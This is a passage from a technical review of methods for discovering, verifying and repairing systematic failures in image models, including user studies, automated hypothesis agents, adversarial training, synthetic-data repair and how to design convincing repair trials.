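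Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, with 20 images from each, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. That gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group. To check a hypothesis such as "giraffes with zebras", the researchers had CLIP rank the giraffe photographs by how well they fitted it, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of giraffes. For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136:

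| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Students who saw only random errors were still correct about a third of the time, which is the baseline for Domino and PlaneSpot. Domino clearly beat it, but PlaneSpot's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

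#### Coherent groups and wrong conclusions

Earlier studies had often judged a group by its coherence, or how many of its images fit one description. PlaneSpot's groups were as coherent as Domino's, and students found both easier to describe than random errors, but far fewer of the hypotheses about PlaneSpot's groups were correct. Coherence also barely predicted whether a hypothesis about an individual group from either method was correct. Hypotheses that fit at least 15 of a group's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about these groups. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06.

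Suppose a model misses 20% of giraffes wherever they stand, and the collection has 500 photographs of giraffes near trees. The model misses the giraffe in 100 of them. A method that favours errors can pick 20 of those 100 and present them as a group. Because the model got every picture in the group wrong, a reader will blame the trees. The group leaves out the 400 photographs in which the model found a giraffe near trees. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for such counterexamples, and some of the students asked to see how well their descriptions held for other images.

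People also interpreted the same group of pictures differently. All three students gave the same explanation, such as broccoli on pizza, for only a quarter of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different explanations. A developer's conclusion may depend on who looked at the pictures.

#### How far the percentages can be trusted

The share of correct hypotheses depends on how the researchers chose the images for comparison. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and the model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Fewer hypotheses would therefore have counted as correct if the researchers had compared them with the whole class. The order of the three conditions stayed the same whichever comparison or threshold they used. Excluding hypotheses with few matching images is a separate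 problem, because these may describe rare conditions in which the model fails.

The study covers only one small model, one dataset and 20 groups per method. A radiologist looking at X-rays might also form better hypotheses than a student looking at giraffes. The study's advantage is that its errors arose naturally, but it cannot measure how many weaknesses Domino missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Researchers can measure that by planting faults, but only for the kinds of fault they think of planting.

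### Language models that name the fault

Both designs need many hours of human attention. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tried to automate the work by having one program caption SNAFUE's patches and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for cats and children, but ChatGPT found no common theme for a set of striped objects, and people did clearly better overall. Language models have since taken on more of the work, including proposing the hypotheses about object detectors that Zhang and colleagues checked against collected images.

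*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) has a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run the whole investigation. The system, SAIA, can generate and edit images, run the model under test on them, and look up the images that score highest. Once it has a conclusion, such as "the model recognises teddy bears in educational settings", it generates images of teddy bears with and without that setting. If the two sets' scores are too close, it revises the conclusion, perhaps to "teddy bears with children", and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

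To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known faults. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that looks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives its normal score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to any other bird. The attributes included colours, materials, backgrounds, and the age or sex of a person in the picture.

The main score is the share of 20 new generated images for which SAIA's description correctly predicts a high or low output. SAIA beat three simpler systems on this measure and improved with each round. But the measure is almost the same as the check SAIA uses to decide whether to revise its answer, so SAIA was likely to have some advantage. GPT-4 also compared the descriptions with the true fault. With strongly planted faults, it chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time, a modest improvement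 over the 50% that would mean a tie.

Faults that involved two attributes were harder to find. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, such as a bench detector that needed the bench to be wooden and on a beach. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five models, probably because it stopped after finding one. It also did worse on faults that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's learned associations limit which hypotheses SAIA tries. This matters more for natural faults, because developers are least likely to have thought of the surprising ones.

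### Small faults and false alarms

None of these tests measures the smallest fault a method can detect, or how often it reports a fault that does not exist. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measures both for JANUS, a method that checks whether a language model makes more errors on questions with some named property, such as a long input.

JANUS divides the questions into two halves. In one half it calculates the gap in error rate between questions with and without each property. It then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no values among the questions, so that any gap is due to chance. For each possible threshold it estimates the share of false findings as

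(L/K) · D ÷ R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D are how many of each have a gap at or above the threshold. Suppose six of ten properties and eight of 200 decoys pass. Chance alone would then account for about 10/200 × 8 = 0.4 of the six, or 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the gap in the other half of the questions has the same direction and is at least ten points.

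Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a difficulty they had built into the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and its error rate was 65% when getting from the project to the code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS and standard statistical tests both found this pattern easily.

They then shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 3–9% of runs, depending on the set of questions. They also simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from 40% by a chosen amount. With 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a rise of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of runs. The rise had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs. JANUS found no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples had too few questions to rule out gaps of 15 points.

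## Repairing models with the failures found

Once a developer has confirmed a failure, the obvious next step is to train the model on it. Adversarial training does this continuously, by running a search during training and teaching the model on whatever the search finds. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

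Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and (x, y) is a training image with its label. The maximum is a search for the worst allowed edit, and the minimum is ordinary training on the edited images. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled images.
2. It runs PGD against the current weights to find a harmful edit of each image.
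3. It calculates the loss on the edited images, using the original labels.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

The search has to start again at every training step, because an edit that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. With ten PGD steps, each training step needs ten forward and backward passes through the network to find the edits and one more to update the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as it would without the search.

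The model also loses accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.14% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for the standard network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. The two networks differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy this training loses. If faint patterns in photographs help predict labels, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a model that has to ignore them loses useful information. But Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 44.04% of images correctly under the four attacks in AutoAttack, which usually reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

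RobustBench's main rankings compare models by their accuracy under such attacks within a fixed norm bound. A high ranking is therefore good evidence of robustness to tiny pixel changes, but not to larger ones. Sivakumar and colleagues tested four ResNet-50 classifiers on their Goldilocks images, which add things like teacups and balloons to a scene. One classifier was trained ordinarily, one adversarially, and two on altered images meant to prepare them for changes of style. None of the three robust classifiers did significantly better than the ordinary one. The main search had targeted images that were hard for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured the other three. Some of the pictures do not contain the labelled object, though, so no training could fix the errors on them.

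Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, report a similar limit for adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method. The training made a classifier more resilient to small changes, but their search still found failures farther from the original images.

### From a failure group to training data

A developer can use a description such as "cows on beaches" to repair a model. They can collect real photographs that fit the description, generate new images, or give more weight to training images that already fit it. They can then retrain the model from the start or fine-tune it, which means training it briefly from its existing weights.

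Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H/14 classifier on 600 real images, 20 from each of 30 topics that people had found with AdaVision. Labeling the images was easy because the topic already gives a classifier's label. For an object detector, someone must also draw a box around the missed object, because marking an image as a failure doesn't record where the object is. Chen and colleagues instead used HiBug2 to tag a pool of unused images, and added those from the worst failure groups to the training data first.

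#### Generating the missing images

*SafeFix* describes a method that makes the images by editing the existing training set. One of its tasks is to tell whether a person in a CelebA photograph is wearing lipstick, and the repair has four steps:

1. Diagnose. A language model proposes attributes, and another model tags the images with them. The program flags a value, such as red hair, if fewer than 5% of the validation images have it and accuracy on those images is at least one percentage point below the overall figure.
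2. Generate. An image generator redraws training photographs with the flagged value. It follows a map of each photograph's edges, which helps to keep the face and pose the same.
3. Filter. A vision-language model answers whether the new picture has the intended attribute and whether the original label still holds. The program keeps the picture only if every answer is yes, and 70–80% pass.
4. Retrain. The program adds the surviving pictures to the training set and trains the model again.

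The filter is necessary because the generator sometimes edits the wrong part of the image. When prompted for red hair, it once turned the background red and left the hair unchanged.

Adding 1,000 pictures of people with red hair, brown skin and sad expressions raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the lipstick task from 90.68% to 91.69%. On a second task, with ten kinds of object from ImageNet, the program flagged pink objects and fabric objects. Adding 100 pictures raised overall accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08%, accuracy on pink objects from 69.90% to 74.76%, and accuracy on fabric objects from 65.85% to 75.61%.

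#### Correcting a wrong search result

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, repair models that search for images by caption and for captions by image. Their method starts from the model's own wrong results. For example, a search for a person playing chess alone might return a picture of several people at a chessboard. This picture is nearly right, so a small edit can turn it into a correct result:

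1. The program takes the highest-ranked wrong results for each training query, one image per caption and five captions per image.
2. A language model checks that the query matches its official answer, and that the "wrong" result is not in fact an acceptable match.
3. A language model writes the smallest edit that would make the result correct, such as removing the other players. An editor makes three versions, and the program keeps the one most similar to the original.
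4. Training moves the query's vector closer to the corrected picture and farther from the uncorrected one.

The two pictures differ mainly in the detail that the model missed, so the model has to learn that detail to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues got only a small improvement when they trained on the wrong results without correcting them.

#### Changing the weights of existing images

To repair a detector's errors on bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues reweighted the training data and left the images unedited. They used a vision-language model to score how well each bicycle in the training photographs fitted that description, and marked every photograph containing a bicycle that scored at least 0.9. They then grouped the objects by class and by whether their photograph was marked, and gave every group the same starting weight, regardless of size. After each training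 step, they multiplied each group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's average loss and η sets how fast the weights change.

Jain and colleagues use their boundary between easy and hard images to decide which training images to weight more heavily. The boundary has to come from another model's embeddings, such as CLIP's. Because the network being trained fit its training images perfectly, a boundary drawn from its own internal values put all of them on the easy side, including those from the underrepresented group, so it could not identify the ones that needed more weight.

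### How much extra data explains

Any additional training may improve a model, whether or not the new images have anything to do with its failures. A trial can measure this by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of data chosen without regard to failures. In the table, higher scores are better:

| Trial | Task | Before | Same amount of other data | Data chosen using failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
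| Gao and colleagues | New images from the 30 failure groups | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Naming kinds of bear | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Locating people's joints | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Detecting cars and pedestrians | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| *SafeFix* | Naming ten kinds of object | 71.81 | 71.98 | 74.08 |
| Liu and colleagues | Finding captions for images | 60.54 | 60.54 | 62.64 |
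| Liu and colleagues | Finding images for captions | 44.15 | 43.69 | 46.11 |

For AdaVision, ordinary web images of the same six classes also produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained. For HiBug2, random images account for nearly two thirds of the gain on bears but only an eighth of the gain on detection. The failures helped in every case, but comparing only the scores before and after would often have exaggerated how much they helped.

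In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the control used the same number of synthetic pairs and the same training schedule, but started from randomly chosen examples instead of the model's errors. The gain disappeared, and since everything else stayed the same, it must have come from starting with the errors.

The result for bicycles is much harder to interpret. Reweighting raised the detector's average precision on bicycles, which measures how well it finds them without false alarms, from 27.20 to 33.59, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 3,252 photographs raised it only to 28.58. But Zhang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high for the reweighted version, so each training step changed the model more. Their adjustable weights can't have had much effect. With η at 0.00001 and about 2,000 steps, a group whose loss was always 1 higher than another's would end with only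 2% more weight. Almost all of the reweighting therefore came from giving every group an equal share at the start, which helps any rare class, even if no one has found a failure group in it. A run with the same learning rate and equal weights for each class, but without the marks for hidden bicycles, would test whether finding that group helped.

### New images of the same group

A repair can appear to work fully on the examples used to make it but barely help on others. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on poses that had caused failures, and it still misclassified most poses of new objects.

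Gao and colleagues guarded against this by testing on 50 new images from each topic. These came from the same web collection as the training images, so they also collected 50 per topic from Google Images and removed duplicates. Accuracy on the Google photographs rose from 76.7% to 90.6%, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary images. This is good evidence that what the model learned about lemons beside tea applies beyond the original collection.

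The SafeFix figures are weaker evidence because SafeFix used the same validation images to identify the failure groups and to measure the repair. A group may score poorly partly because of chance errors in one training run, and would then tend to improve after any retraining. The groups are also small. The percentages for pink objects correspond to 72 correct images out of 103 before the repair and 77 after it. The percentages for fabric objects are consistent with a gain of as few as four images out of 41, and at most 12 out of 123.

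Overall, the model got 59 more of the 2,600 validation images right. The pink and fabric groups account for at most 17 of these, even if no image was in both groups, so most of the improvement was on images that the repair did not target. That could be a useful side effect of the repair or chance variation between training runs. Repeating both runs several times would help to distinguish the two.

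The red-hair result raises a similar doubt. *SafeFix* gives the original accuracy on red-haired people as 89.01% in one place and 90.02% (559 out of 621) in another, and only the first figure meets the threshold for a failure group. After the researchers added 10,000 pictures, the model got 567 right, only eight more than before.

The tests of HiBug2 and RePair used separate images, but their scores cover the whole test set. These scores show that the models improved, but not that the failures that prompted the new training data became rarer. The score for bicycles has the same limit, since it covers all bicycles, not just those behind a person.

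### Damage elsewhere

Training on one group can move errors to another. If a model learns to answer "lemon" more often, it will get more lemons right but may also start calling other things lemons. Overall accuracy would hardly show this, because each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes contributes at most 0.1 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues therefore chose 19 control topics where a bad repair was likely to cause errors. The original model often labelled lemons next to tea as "consommé", for example, so they checked whether the repaired model could still recognise consommé. Accuracy on the control topics was 91.3% before the repair and 91.9% after it, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%. *SafeFix* criticises this kind of simple fine-tuning because it can make a model fail on images it used to get right. Gao and colleagues did not see this happen, but they warn that smaller models may be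 more likely to forget what they had learned. To prevent this, they suggest mixing in some of the original training data or averaging the old and new weights.

SafeFix reports a case in which a repair may have done slight damage. The researchers added pictures of red-haired people to the training data of a CLIP model for which red hair was not a failure group, and accuracy on red-haired people fell by 0.81 points. They take this as a reason to diagnose each model before repairing it, but the drop is a change of five answers on 621 images and could easily be chance.

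Bad edits can also cancel the benefit. When Liu and colleagues used an older image editor, the score for finding images from captions fell to 43.86, slightly below the 44.15 from ordinary training. Editors sometimes redrew the whole scene instead of just the wrong detail. People judged 800 of the pairs made with the editors used for the main results and found that 92.5% had the intended contrast. The rate was 98.5% for captions from COCO and 87.0% for images from Flickr30K, both collections of everyday photographs. The repaired model also improved on all four measures of a separate test of whether models connect attributes, relations and word order correctly.

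When researchers already know which groups are at risk, they can report accuracy on the worst-performing group. Zhang and colleagues did this after retraining a classifier's last layer with failure groups from several discovery methods. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy was between 88.9% and 90.4% for every method, and it varied about as much between runs of the same method. On CelebA, it ranged from 60.0% to 88.2%. The quality of the discovered groups can therefore matter a great deal for repair, but the differences may be too small to detect on an easier dataset.

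### Searching again after the repair

A model that passes these tests may still fail in ways nobody has looked for yet. Sagar and colleagues include a second search in their method. Their program uses reinforcement learning to choose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation, and receives a larger reward when the classifier is more confident in a wrong answer. It found 499 failures in AlexNet, while random search found 33.

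A person then looks at a map of the results and chooses which failures to repair, because the search does not account for where the model will be used. If a car's detector fails equally often in snow and rain, but the car will drive only in a tropical city, the developer can ignore the failures in snow. The researchers fine-tune the model on the chosen failures and run the search again.

The second search found fewer failures in all three image classifiers. For the most accurate one, EfficientNet, the selected combination caused fewer failures, but smaller peaks in failures appeared at other combinations. Two programs that summarise text showed the same pattern. One was most vulnerable to the deletion of a random word before the repair and to the repetition of one afterwards.

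Sagar and colleagues also repaired an image generator that drew too many men in certain jobs. They fine-tuned it on pictures of both men and women, and the ratio of men to women fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to 54%. The worst prompt changed from one about an artist in a research centre to one about a scientist in a corporate office. They warn that reducing one failure may increase another, and propose repeating the process until the user is satisfied. They did not compare the result with a model fine-tuned on the same amount of other data, so extra training could explain part of the improvement.

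Repeated searches tend to yield less. RePair's first round produced about 107,000 training pairs. The second round, which searched the repaired model, added 32,800, and the third added 14,800. The score for finding captions rose by 2.10 points in the first round, 0.38 in the second and 0.09 in the third. After the repair, SafeFix's diagnosis flagged seven groups instead of 13 on the ten kinds of object and four instead of ten on the lipstick task, although these counts depend on the thresholds.

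In all of these trials, the second search was the same kind as the first. That is a lenient test, because the repair had prepared the model for that kind of search. For example, the age classifiers retrained on ZOOM's images nearly always withstood another attack by ZOOM but rarely withstood one by UMO.

### What a convincing repair trial needs

A trial should be able to separate a real repair from extra training, memorised examples and errors that have moved. It could work as follows:

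1. Divide the group's images before training begins. Use some to identify the failure, some to repair it and some only for the final test. The test images should be real, and at least some should come from a different source.
2. Train several copies of the model in each of three ways: with no new data, with an equal amount of ordinary data from the same classes, and with data from the failure group. Use the same learning rate and number of steps for all of them.
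3. Measure the failure rate on the group, on related groups that the repair might damage, and on the ordinary test set.
4. Search all the copies again with equal effort, using both the original method and a different one. Have people check the failures, because a better model will have a larger share of false ones.

The test also needs enough images. If a repair reduces a group's failure rate from 30% to 20%, errors on 50 test images fall from 15 to 10, which could easily be chance. A test needs about 290 images for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, or usually fewer if both models are tested on the same images. Gao and colleagues had only 50 images per topic, but the 1,500 images across all 30 topics are plenty for measuring the average.

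Their trial comes closest to this design. It used new images from two sources, an equal amount of ordinary data and carefully chosen control topics. It covered only six classes and one round of repair, and the researchers did not search the repaired model for new failures.

### Acting on a failure without retraining

Knowing when a model fails can be useful even if the developer lacks the images needed to repair it or has no access to its weights. Gao and colleagues give the example of driving systems that outline objects badly in unusual weather. An operator who knows this can use the system more cautiously in that weather.

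A restriction would also make sense for the chest X-ray classifier studied by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, which did worse on collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A hospital could stop the classifier from moving these patients down the queue and have a radiologist read their images first. Staff know whether a patient has a drain before the classifier gives its answer, so they can apply the rule. It would be much harder to restrict a detector's use around bicycles hidden by people, because the system would have to detect the bicycle before it could apply the restriction.

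Sometimes the fix is to change the software around the model. The simulated car that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road needed a rule for monitoring the pavement, which more training images would not have provided.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes adding a hint to the question when a vision-language model is available only through a public interface. A smaller model predicts what kind of mistake the larger one is likely to make on that input, and the hint warns against it. The paper divides mistakes into 12 kinds, and for 73–78% of errors the correct kind was among the smaller model's top two predictions. Picking two kinds at random would succeed 17% of the time, and always picking the two most common kinds would do better.
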